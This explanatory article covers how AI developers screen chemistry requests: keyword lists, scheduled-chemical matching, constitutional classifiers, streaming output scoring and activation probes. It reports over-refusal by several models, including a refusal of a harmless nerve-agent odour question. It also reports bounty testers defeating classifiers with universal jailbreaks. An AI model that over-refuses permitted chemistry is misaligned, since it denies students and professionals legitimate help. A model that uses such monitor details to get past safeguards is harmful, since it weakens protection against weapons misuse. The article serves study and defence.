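# Screening AI systems for chemical misuse without refusing legitimate chemistry

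## What do AI systems screen for in chemistry, and what counts as an error?

AI developers use chemical misuse screening to try to stop their models from helping anyone make chemical weapons, explosives, poisons or illegal drugs. The same models answer ordinary chemistry questions from students, doctors, farmers and plant engineers, which can mention the same substances as harmful requests. A doctor may ask how to treat a factory worker who has inhaled phosgene, a toxic gas used in making plastics, while someone else may ask for help producing it to hurt people. Refusing the doctor could delay a patient's treatment, and answering the other person could contribute to a killing. A screen that reacts only to the name of the substance will make one of these errors because it treats both requests the same way.

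### What developers prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who uses its Claude models, gives a fair picture of the range of chemical misuse that AI systems screen for. Users may not design, produce, acquire or deploy chemical weapons, their precursors (the ingredients for making them) or their means of delivery. The same clause covers explosives, including improvised explosive devices. Another clause forbids altering a chemical agent to make it more lethal, more persistent in the environment, or harder to detect or treat. Controlled drugs fall under a separate heading on breaking the law, which bans only their illegal production, purchase and sale, so a licensed manufacturer's work is permitted. Poisons have no separate clause, but several others cover them, including those on "dangerous materials", violence against individuals and methods of suicide.

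Automated enforcement of these rules is uneven, with the heaviest filters aimed at weapons that could kill many people. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, that model's filters screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company does not intend them to block general scientific discussion or educational content. Conventional explosives and recreational drugs fall outside that scope, so they are presumably left to the model's training and to action against accounts.

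Chemistry also tends to share its safeguards with biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* rates all three models in that family as "High" for "Biological and Chemical risk", a single category in the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for one of the company's most capable models, lists toxicology, drug design and molecular design as restricted areas of biology. It says that flagged requests in "biology, chemistry, and life sciences" may go to a less capable model. A filter designed mainly to address pathogens can therefore flag a chemist's request.

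### A weapon defined by purpose

International law met the overlap between useful and dangerous chemistry long before AI developers did. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons worldwide, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers it. Under Article II, which the OPCW publishes, every toxic chemical and every precursor is a chemical weapon unless two conditions hold: the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are

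- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful uses;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

"Toxic chemical" is just as broad a term, covering anything whose chemical action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the test of intent the general purpose criterion and explains that, under it, a chemical meant for weapons use is a chemical weapon even if it appears on no list.

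By this test, phosgene is a raw material in a polyurethane factory and a weapon in an artillery shell. An engineer at the factory can ask detailed questions about producing it and stay well within the treaty, so even the line between "treatment" and "production" is only a rough guide to who means harm. An AI system is badly placed to apply the test because it usually has only a few lines of text from a stranger, who can claim any purpose. OPCW inspectors, by contrast, can tour a plant, compare its records with its declarations and take samples.

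The Convention's three schedules of chemicals have a narrower purpose. They determine which chemicals member states must declare and which plants inspectors may visit, and the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The schedules differ largely in how useful their chemicals are to civilians. Schedule 1 lists agents such as sarin, along with close precursors, that have little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons, or are important in making them, but that industry may produce on a large scale.

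Inspection thresholds follow the same gradient, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016). Any declared Schedule 1 production facility is open to inspection. For Schedule 2, the threshold is between 10 kilograms and 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical. A Schedule 3 plant is open to inspection only if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year.

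A filter built directly from the schedules would block questions about some ordinary products, such as hand cleaner, but allow questions about a chlorine attack. The OPCW's *Most traded scheduled chemicals 2022* (2022) describes 49 substances from Schedules 2 and 3 and their commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, on Schedule 2, is used in inks, cosmetics, textile processing and arthritis drugs. Hydrogen cyanide, on Schedule 3, is a starting material for nylon and a fumigant for ships and warehouses. Triethanolamine, also on Schedule 3, is in waterless hand cleaners, floor polish and toiletries. Chlorine is on no schedule, but the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* singles it out as a very widely used industrial chemical that attackers have used as a weapon in recent years.

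### How chemists identify a molecule

A request can identify a substance by its common name, CAS registry number or structure string. Many substances have a long list of common names, and the OPCW brochure gives more than a dozen synonyms for triethanolamine. A CAS registry number is a unique number that the Chemical Abstracts Service, part of the American Chemical Society, assigns to a substance, such as 102-71-6 for triethanolamine. A structure string encodes a molecule's atoms and bonds as one line of text for use in databases and software. The two usual formats are SMILES, in which ethanol (ordinary alcohol) is CCO, and InChI.

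*Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), an OPCW guide for diplomats, repeats a warning from the organisation's scientific advisers against relying on CAS registry numbers alone to determine whether the Chemical Weapons Convention lists a chemical. Some entries in the Convention's schedules name a single substance, but others cover every chemical with a given core structure and a permitted range of side groups, including molecules the schedules never name.

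### Where screening acts

Developers can intervene in the model itself, on the text going in, on the text coming out, and on the user's account.

Anthropic trains Claude to decline questions about producing chemical or biological weapons, according to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The model itself generates the refusal, without a separate component, and the user sees it as an ordinary reply.

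Filters on input and output are separate programs, usually classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that score how likely a text is to be harmful. When the score passes a set threshold, the system blocks the text or sends it for a closer check. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. In the company's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Filtering both input and output makes sense because an innocent-looking question may draw out a hazardous procedure, and an alarming one may need only safety advice in reply.

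According to Anthropic, the checks on Fable 5 cover stored memory, web search results, uploaded files and content from connected applications as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The block may come before the answer starts or partway through it.

OpenAI arranges its layers differently. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, GPT-5.6 has a two-stage monitor in which a fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the response breaks the rules. On the two larger models, other classifiers monitor the network's internal activity as it generates an answer. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to resume.

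Account-level review covers a longer period and can draw on a pattern of behaviour across many conversations. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. It also tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", which matters to a chemist whose legitimate work triggers the filter every week.

Users can't easily tell these layers apart. When they get no useful answer, the cause may be the model's own caution, a filter that reacted to the question, or a filter that reacted to a paragraph in an attached file. Fable 5's apps show a notice when they switch to another model, but such a notice may not identify the text that triggered the switch. Researchers who count refusals in a public app are measuring every layer at once. To measure only the effect of the model's training, they can run a downloaded model on a private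 computer with no filters attached.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless request that the screening blocks or flags, and a false negative is a dangerous request that it lets through. Over-refusal means that the model or a filter refuses a request the system should have answered.

Two ratios describe how well a screen performs. Recall is the share of dangerous requests that the screen flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are dangerous. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are dangerous. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 100 of 100,000 chemistry requests are dangerous, and a classifier flags 90% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the rest.

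| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. The classifier blocks about eleven harmless requests for every dangerous one it blocks, even though it handles 99% of harmless requests correctly. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging it, because a system that blocked nothing would be right 99.9% of the time, while this classifier is right 99.0% of the time.

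The general relation is short. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless requests that the screen blocks, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, *f* controls the result. To raise precision to one half in the example, the developer would have to cut *f* from 1% to about 0.09% without losing any recall. By the same formula, the classifier would have a precision of 99% on a test set split evenly between dangerous and harmless prompts, so laboratory results can overstate how well a filter will perform in use. The real base rate in chemistry is hard to establish because false negatives don't show up in the logs unless someone finds them later.

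Adding a layer of screening reduces one type of error and increases the other, depending on how the layers are combined. Suppose two classifiers each catch 90% of dangerous requests, wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. If either can block a request, only 1% of dangerous requests get through, but the share of harmless requests blocked rises to about 2%. If both must agree to block, only 0.01% of harmless requests are blocked, but recall falls to 81%. In practice, the layers read the same text and tend to make mistakes on the same wording, so the actual gains are smaller.

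A filter can easily eliminate missed misuse by blocking every request, or false positives by blocking none. Developers have begun to report the two errors together. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals, though the comparison covers harmful requests in general, not chemistry in particular. The two errors also differ in severity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends a deliberately broad filter by arguing that misuse of so capable a model could be catastrophic, whereas a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model.

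All of these figures depend on what counts as harmless. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, and for Fable 5 that scope includes dual-use work, meaning work that could serve either good or harmful ends. The company also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign, and it does count those as false positives. If a toxicologist asks an honest question about a dual-use compound, blocking it is correct under the classifier's rules but a false positive when judged by the toxicologist's purpose, which is the reading the Convention's purpose test would support. A developer can therefore publish a low error rate for a filter that working chemists find obstructive, without either side having miscalculated.

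## Why do lists of words and substances misfire on chemistry?

The simplest way to screen a chemistry question is to compare it with a list. A keyword filter looks for words, and a substance-list match looks for particular chemicals, whatever name the user gives them. Neither accounts for why someone is asking, and a dangerous request may mention nothing on the list.

### How the two kinds of list work

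A keyword filter usually converts the text to lower case and splits it into words and short phrases. It then looks up each one in a stored list and counts the matches. If the count reaches a set number, the system blocks the text or sends it for a closer check. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used such a list to remove hazardous biology from a model's training data and required at least two matches. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes similar work at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That work scored each document by the density of hazardous names, so one mention in a long text counted for less than one in a short text.

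Software that uses a substance list first converts any chemical it finds in a request to a standard identifier, such as a CAS registry number or a structure, then compares that with a list of controlled chemicals. *ChemCrow* (2023) describes an early example, an agent that connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to chemistry software and a robotic laboratory. Whenever a user asked for a synthesis, the agent looked up the molecule's CAS number in the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules and in the precursor list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. If it found a match, it stopped work. A second tool checked a public database for an official "Explosive" hazard rating, since the weapons lists are not meant to cover explosives.

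Matching substances by registry number depends on having the right numbers. According to *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021*, a substance occasionally has more than one registry number, and many free chemistry websites carry numbers that nobody has validated. A table of numbers also can't contain every chemical the Convention covers. Costanzi (2023) points out that the Australia Group's precursor list names every chemical individually, but the Convention's entries for whole families include chemicals that nobody has made yet.

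Newer software therefore works with molecular structures. American University describes a tool called CMF-CW that converts names and other identifiers into structures, then checks them against both individual controlled chemicals and families of them. This should miss fewer controlled chemicals, but it doesn't establish the user's purpose.

### Shared names and shared operations

Harmless and dangerous chemistry share much of their vocabulary. Under one classifier prompt, reproduced in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), a model should pass conversations whose purpose is clearly industrial, academic, medical, environmental, regulatory, historical or defensive, provided they contain no guidance for an attack. People in all of these fields have to name toxic chemicals. A nurse looks up first aid for chlorine exposure, a student writes about gas attacks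 in the First World War, an exporter checks whether a solvent needs a licence, and a laboratory manager asks how to dispose of old cyanide.

Requiring more matches before blocking doesn't solve this. Safety and regulatory texts often contain the largest number of names of hazardous substances, and a poisons handbook or a treaty annex could exceed almost any threshold. A dangerous question may be only one line long, with too few matches to be blocked.

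A list of hazardous names can also miss harmful questions about laboratory operations. Someone with a harmful aim may need help with only one step, such as distillation, and may ask about it without naming a hazardous substance. But distillation, which separates liquids by their boiling points, is also used to make whisky, petrol, perfume and purified water, and filtering, drying and heating are just as common. If the developer adds "distillation" to the list to catch the harmful question, the filter will also flag a good part of any introductory chemistry course.

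### A worked example

Suppose a chemistry assistant receives 990 harmless questions and 10 dangerous ones. If 50 of the harmless questions and 7 of the dangerous ones contain a word on the filter's list, the filter flags 57 questions. Its precision is 7 out of 57, or about 12%, and its recall is 7 out of 10, or 70%.

The developer could then shorten the list, for example to only the names of military agents, or lengthen it, for example by adding industrial chemicals and common operations. The table gives invented but plausible results for the original list and both variants.

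| List | Harmless questions flagged | Dangerous questions flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 12 of 990 | 4 of 10 | 25% | 40% |
| Original | 50 of 990 | 7 of 10 | 12% | 70% |
| Longer | 240 of 990 | 9 of 10 | 4% | 90% |

Lengthening the list catches two additional dangerous questions but flags 190 additional harmless ones. Shortening it flags 38 fewer harmless questions but misses three additional dangerous ones. The developer can reduce either kind of error by changing the list's length, but not both, because the words added or removed appear in both dangerous and harmless questions.

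The base rate in the example also favors the filter. At one in a thousand, the original list's precision would fall to about 1.4%.

### A list measured on real text

O'Brien and colleagues tested a list of 6,178 terms, though in biology rather than chemistry. They had a language model extract specialised terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous topics and check that each was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances across the hazardous and general biology papers were in the hazardous ones.

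The list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in tests. Of the documents it flagged, 58% were hazardous in a test set built from scientific papers and 44% in one that also included web pages. Hazardous documents made up more than a third of both sets, so precision would be much lower on real traffic, where they are rarer. The published figures imply that the list flagged about half of the harmless documents in the first set and more than two-thirds in the second. The second set was especially hard because the list had already flagged its web pages.

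The entries include *Taq* DNA polymerase, an enzyme that laboratories everywhere use to copy DNA, and memory B cells, a normal part of the immune system. Both appear in papers on dangerous viruses but also in much other biology, which helps explain the errors.

The list flagged 8.4% of documents in the main body of training data. It flagged 9.4% in a smaller, more scientific collection, and a trained classifier that reread those flagged documents cleared nearly half of them. Documents are longer than most questions, so they have more chances to contain a listed term, but the result still resembles the bottom row of the table, with high recall and a great many false positives.

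### Trained models can pick up the same habit

A language model often does better than a list because it processes the whole sentence, but training can make it respond to individual words almost as a keyword filter would.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight fairly small open models. They took 130 harmful prompts that all eight had answered at least some of the time and added a harm-related word, unrelated to the prompt, to the end of each. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. Refusals also rose in a related test on one of the models, where they counted only cases in which the model could pick out the word that didn't belong when asked in a separate chat.

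Refusing more harmful prompts isn't necessarily an error, so the test on harmless prompts is more direct evidence of over-refusal. It used 20 harmless prompts that one model refused less than 1% of the time. Adding single words to which the model was especially sensitive, mostly sexual terms and slurs, raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with adding neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, which makes its behaviour a little easier to understand.

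Zhang and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. Just before a model begins its answer, different harm-related words shift its internal state in much the same direction. When the researchers artificially added that shift while models processed prompts without an inserted word, the models refused more often, so the word's effect is partly separate from the meaning of the request. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far this applies to the largest commercial models.

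*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, October 2025) presents the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark, which has 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones in 12 types, such as definitions, historical events and figures of speech. Each prompt has a "Focus" label marking the words likely to cause a refusal. Many of the unsafe prompts are close copies of safe ones, with only the element that made the original harmless removed or changed. A model that reacts mainly to the Focus words will tend to treat both versions alike.

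People then read the answers of four open models and sorted them into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Counting both kinds of refusal, DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the safe prompts, Llama-3.3 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder 21.1% and Qwen2-VL 27.4%. All four answered all 25 definition prompts, including one about the chemical composition of sarin, so a notorious name alone was not enough to trigger a refusal. Yet Qwen2-VL refused 48% of the questions about historical events and DeepSeek-Coder refused 20%, while the other two models answered them all. Few of the benchmark's published examples concern chemistry, so it is better evidence of over-refusal in general than of how often chemists encounter it.

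The models that refused the fewest safe prompts also refused fewer unsafe ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused about 81% of the unsafe prompts and Qwen2-VL about 91%. Yuan and colleagues then reduced the influence of trigger words in several Llama models. In one of them, compliance with safe prompts rose from 86.8% to 96.4%, but compliance with unsafe prompts also rose, from 28.5% to 44.0%. Trigger words evidently carry some information about danger, so models learn to rely on them and developers can't simply make models ignore them.

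### Refusing to say whether a nerve agent smells

*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several companies on 1,010 questions. In 175 of them, the model only had to say whether a substance has an odour. Claude Opus 4.6 refused when the substance was tabun, a nerve agent. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, answered, as did the GPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama models. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 also refused the question about thiofanox, a pesticide.

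Makri and colleagues argue that the tabun question is legitimate toxicology, because people who design protective equipment or assess exposure need to know how a nerve agent can be detected. A one-word answer about the smell of a long-documented agent gives nobody a way to alter it, even though detection also matters to attackers and Anthropic's policy forbids helping to make an agent harder to detect. This looks like a clear false positive, most likely caused by the substance's name.

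The measured effect was small. Opus 4.6 lost two correct answers to refusals on the odour questions at its highest setting, and it still had the best overall score of any model tested. Makri and colleagues infer that Anthropic had strengthened a safety filter between the two versions, though a change in the model's own training could have the same visible effect.

Makri and colleagues and Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, both found that refusal can also depend on how the same compound is written. Models can also refuse questions that don't concern weapons. Wang and colleagues asked Fable 5 800 questions about basic properties, such as molecular weight and the number of rings, and it refused between 38 and 75 of them, depending on its reasoning setting. From a separate set of synthesis requests, they concluded that models rely on learned associations with certain categories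 and structures rather than on "a uniform notion of chemical risk".

### Is refusing a toxicity question an error?

ChemBench, a collection of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, gave a similar result to the smell benchmark. According to Makri and colleagues, safety filters lowered models' scores on its toxicity questions. A poor score on these questions may therefore reflect refusals as well as gaps in knowledge, and someone choosing a model for a poisons centre would want to distinguish the two.

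*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) interprets ChemBench's toxicity and safety questions in the opposite way. It treats them as a measure of dual-use knowledge, so under that reading higher accuracy means higher risk, and a model that declines to answer has become safer. Both readings have some basis, since knowing which substances are poisonous helps people avoid them and could help someone choose one. A refusal rate on these questions can't show which reading is right, because the two sides disagree about whether the refusals are errors.

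A model may also refuse chemistry questions that have no obvious hazard. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions that included images from laboratory work. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused half of the questions on laboratory safety, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused none. The researchers thought safety training was the probable cause. But GPT-4o also refused about half of the questions on crystal symmetry and 37% of those on microscope images, where any hazard is hard to see. Some of its refusals must have had another trigger, perhaps the images or the form of the question.

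### Where lists still help

Lists remain in use because they take little compute, are predictable and are easy to audit. String matching took the least compute of the methods that Chen and colleagues tried. In the main training set that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, more than 90% of documents needed no check beyond a simple lookup. A list always gives the same result for the same text, whereas a language model may answer a prompt on one attempt and refuse it on the next. When a list blocks a harmless question, a reviewer can quickly find and delete the entry responsible. Correcting the same mistake in a trained model may require new examples and another round of training.

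However, a list may add little to a good classifier. When Chen and colleagues combined their list of hazardous names with a trained classifier, the balance between safety and usefulness did not consistently improve. They suggest that the classifier was already catching much of the same material. Their experiment was on training data, so a list might still help when screening users' questions.

Lists work best when the main question is what the substance is. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* describes a database of the chemicals and chemical families on eight control lists, intended to strengthen export controls while making lawful trade easier. A customs officer clearing a shipment needs to know whether any of those lists covers the chemical, and a good structure match can answer that. The officer can then ask for a licence,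 which a chat filter usually can't do.

An AI agent about to order a chemical or start a robotic synthesis likewise has a specific molecule and action to check. ChemCrow's automatic check ran at that point, so it could let a history question through. But it treated all three schedules alike and would have stopped a request to make triethanolamine for hand cleaner. Asking for proof of authorisation would work better in many of those cases than stopping the request outright.

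A list can also serve as a first stage that selects requests for a slower, more accurate check. False positives then use extra computing time, but users don't notice them unless the second check makes the same mistake. False negatives are more serious, because a request the list misses never reaches the second check. With the original list in the worked example, even a perfect second check would leave the system's recall at 70%. A first-stage list therefore has to be long, like the one O'Brien and colleagues built, and the second check has to be good enough to clear the many harmless requests that a long list flags.

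## How does a trained classifier tell permitted chemistry from prohibited chemistry?

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can score the same word differently in different sentences. Dangerous chemistry requests are rare in real traffic, so examples of them are hard to find. The best-documented design for chemistry is still Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic described in January 2025. In this design, a language model writes the examples from a set of written rules.

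### Two lists of rules

The rules form a classifier constitution, which has a harmful list and a harmless list. In Anthropic's published version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering a Schedule 1 chemical, the group that includes sarin. It also covers evading export controls or suppliers' checks for chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2. Most industrial chemistry falls outside those categories, including the work of the engineer at the phosgene plant. But the schedules don't set a sharp boundary, because the classifier's instructions also refer more broadly to any information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons.

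For Schedule 1 chemicals, the list does not distinguish between purposes. A defence laboratory that makes a small amount of an agent to test gas masks may be acting lawfully under the Convention, but its questions about production match the same rule as a terrorist's. The classifier prompt in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* is closer to the Convention's test. It calls for a "yes" when a conversation links toxic chemicals to hostile use or gives usable guidance for an attack, even if the user presents the question as hypothetical or as research. This prompt should flag fewer legitimate specialists, but it relies more on what users claim about themselves.

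Other researchers have adopted the constitutional approach. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses Anthropic's harmful list for chemistry almost word for word. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that anyone can download, has a much wider scope. Its harmful list has one line for chemical agents and one for their precursors, alongside entries for malware, fraud, self-harm, improvised explosives and illegal drugs.

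Anthropic's harmless list has three parts:

- About forty topics in permitted chemistry, including common medicines, household chemicals, high-school laboratory work, fireworks, metallurgy and wastewater treatment. Very basic or vague information about chemical weapons is also on the list.
- Harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as forging an identity card or writing ransomware. They count as harmless here because the classifier has only one job. Bomb-making is in this group too, so other safeguards have to deal with it.
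- Harmless topics outside chemistry, such as writing a film review or explaining game theory.

Some entries in the third group reuse words from the harmful list. They include purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production, getting into a college laboratory and developing "release systems" for a computer program. These entries are probably there to stop the classifier from treating words such as "purify" and "scale up" as signs of danger, as a keyword filter would.

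### From rules to training examples

A language model with no training in refusal writes questions for every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. Software then produces many variants of each example by translating or paraphrasing it, changing the instructions around it, or rewriting it in the style of known attacks. The variants keep the original label, so the classifier learns to score a request the same in French as in English.

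Anthropic adds ordinary harmless questions and answers, which it obtained from contractors, not from its users. It then trains two classifiers on the combined data, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. At a fixed false positive rate, the classifiers caught more attacks when trained on more data, and generally when the data had more kinds of variation.

Anthropic got its best classifiers by starting from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Classifiers built on a model that already refused harmful requests did worse. Anthropic suggests that such a model may already treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas the constitution permits some of these discussions. This fits the evidence from Zhang and colleagues that safety training can leave a model reacting to single words.

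### What the harmless list contributes

To measure the value of the harmless list, Anthropic retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from it but kept the contractors' pool of ordinary requests. Including the list's examples improved the classifiers' robustness, or ability to catch attacks, by more than 40%.

Training on examples of harmless chemistry helps a classifier catch dangerous chemistry, probably because of how the threshold is set. Anthropic sets it so that the system wrongly blocks no more than a fixed share of harmless requests. Suppose a classifier that has never trained on school chemistry gives a student's question about acids a score of 0.7. The threshold then has to be above 0.7 to let the question through, so a dangerous request that scores 0.6 also gets through. If training on harmless examples lowers the question's score to 0.1, the developer can set the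 threshold at 0.3 and block the dangerous request. The developer could instead keep recall at its old level and have fewer false positives.

Removing any of the three parts of the list made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single part was the most important for both. The contractors' pool alone was not enough, presumably because few ordinary requests come close to the boundary between permitted and prohibited chemistry.

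Developers can also use the harmless list to correct a classifier's mistakes. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic found categories that an earlier classifier had over-refused, added them to the list and retrained, which reduced false positives. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, and a later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Anthropic expanded the list between those versions but also changed the thresholds and the training data, so the list's share of the improvement is unknown.

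### Scoring an unfinished answer

Chat systems show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waited for the end would be too late. The output classifier therefore produces a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. The score at token *t* is

*s*ₜ = probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given tokens 1 to *t*.

The system stops the answer as soon as *s*ₜ exceeds the threshold, so the outcome depends only on the highest score.

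This design can produce false positives from harmless phrases. An answer to a doctor about treating nerve-agent poisoning might begin by explaining how the agent affects the body. If the score passes the threshold during that explanation, the doctor never sees the paragraph on antidotes, which would have made the purpose clear. The classifier can't lower its score later and restore the answer.

Longer answers are more likely to trigger a false alarm. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average answer was about 607 tokens long. If each token in a harmless answer had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a false alarm, independently of the others, the system would stop about 0.6% of harmless answers of that length. It would stop about 3% of those five times as long. Scores at neighbouring tokens are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how small chances accumulate.

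When Anthropic trained the classifier, its score at every position initially counted towards its error. The emphasis then moved gradually to the highest score so far, because that score determines whether an answer is stopped. A high score in the middle of a harmless training answer therefore added more to the error, so the classifier learned to avoid it.

The opposite error is stopping too late, when the user may already have read something dangerous. Anthropic tested for this on 10,000 answers from simulated attacks by cutting off each blocked answer where its score first crossed the threshold. An automated grader judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful, about 1.2% of the attempts.

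### What the paid testers found

Anthropic tested the prototype with a paid red team, people who try to defeat a safeguard so that the developer can find its weaknesses. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single method that makes the model answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. The most successful tester got answers to six of the ten that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. The prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test shows how well the method can resist attack when false positives hardly matter.

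The later version, which covers only chemical weapons, is more relevant to daily use. In automated tests, thousands of simulated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a version of Claude with only refusal training, and 4.4% of the time once Anthropic added the classifiers. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a chemical-weapons demonstration to the public. The system held for five days, but by the end of the week four of the 339 participants had obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could not, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the result shows that people can defeat the method, though the first test may have suggested otherwise.

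### Judging the answer together with its question

In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor with three main changes. The first replaces the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the user's question alone, then keeps scoring the question and answer together as the model writes the answer.

A classifier can judge a chemistry answer better if it also receives the question. "Filter the solid, wash it and let it dry" could come from a school practical on aspirin or from the synthesis of a prohibited chemical, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The question can provide the context needed to identify either case.

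The change was mainly meant to reduce false negatives. Anthropic counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever testers found a way to get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. But at the older rate they would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. The two systems also guarded different Claude models. The share of real traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038%, which suggests that the extra context also reduced false positives. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the older pair.

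### A cheap first stage

The second change reduces computation by having a small classifier score every exchange and send only those it flags to a larger, more accurate one. Anthropic set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests, and about 10% of traffic went on to the larger one.

Most false positives at this point, like those from a first-stage list, only use extra computing time. Of 100,000 requests, roughly 10,000 would get a second check, and the complete system would refuse about 36. A single classifier with the first stage's threshold would have refused all 10,000.

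Requiring both stages to flag a request barely changed either error rate compared with running the larger classifier on everything, although it should lower false positives and raise false negatives. The two-stage system had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, nearly the same rate as the exchange classifier, and refused 0.036% of traffic. Anthropic had also moved to newer underlying models, which may have offset some first-stage misses. The clear gain was in computation, which fell by a factor of 5.4.

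No participant in the paid programme found a single method that got this system to answer all the questions in full detail. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Probes on the model's own activations

The third change makes the first stage almost free. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations at each of its layers. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads those numbers directly, so there is no need for a second model to process the text again. At token *t*, its score is

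*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀ*ψ*ₜ + *b*).

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations, *W* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds *b*. The total, called the logit *z*ₜ, can be any number, and the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of zero gives a probability of 50%. In Anthropic's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

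A raw probe has the same weakness as the earlier output classifier, because a single token with an unusual activation could stop a harmless answer. Anthropic therefore averages the logits over the last 16 tokens during training:

*m*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose the tokens in a safety answer have logits of −4, or a probability of about 2%, until the name of a nerve agent produces a logit of +6, or 99.8%. Without averaging, a probe with a 50% threshold would flag the answer at that word. The average of fifteen values of −4 and one of +6 is about −3.4, a probability of roughly 3%, so the answer continues. Seven of the sixteen tokens in the window would have to be at +6 to raise the average above zero.

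| Tokens at +6 in the window of 16 | Average logit | Probability | Above a 50% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.4 | 3% | No |
| 4 | −1.5 | 18% | No |
| 7 | 0.4 | 59% | Yes |

In live use, Anthropic applies the same principle but replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number.

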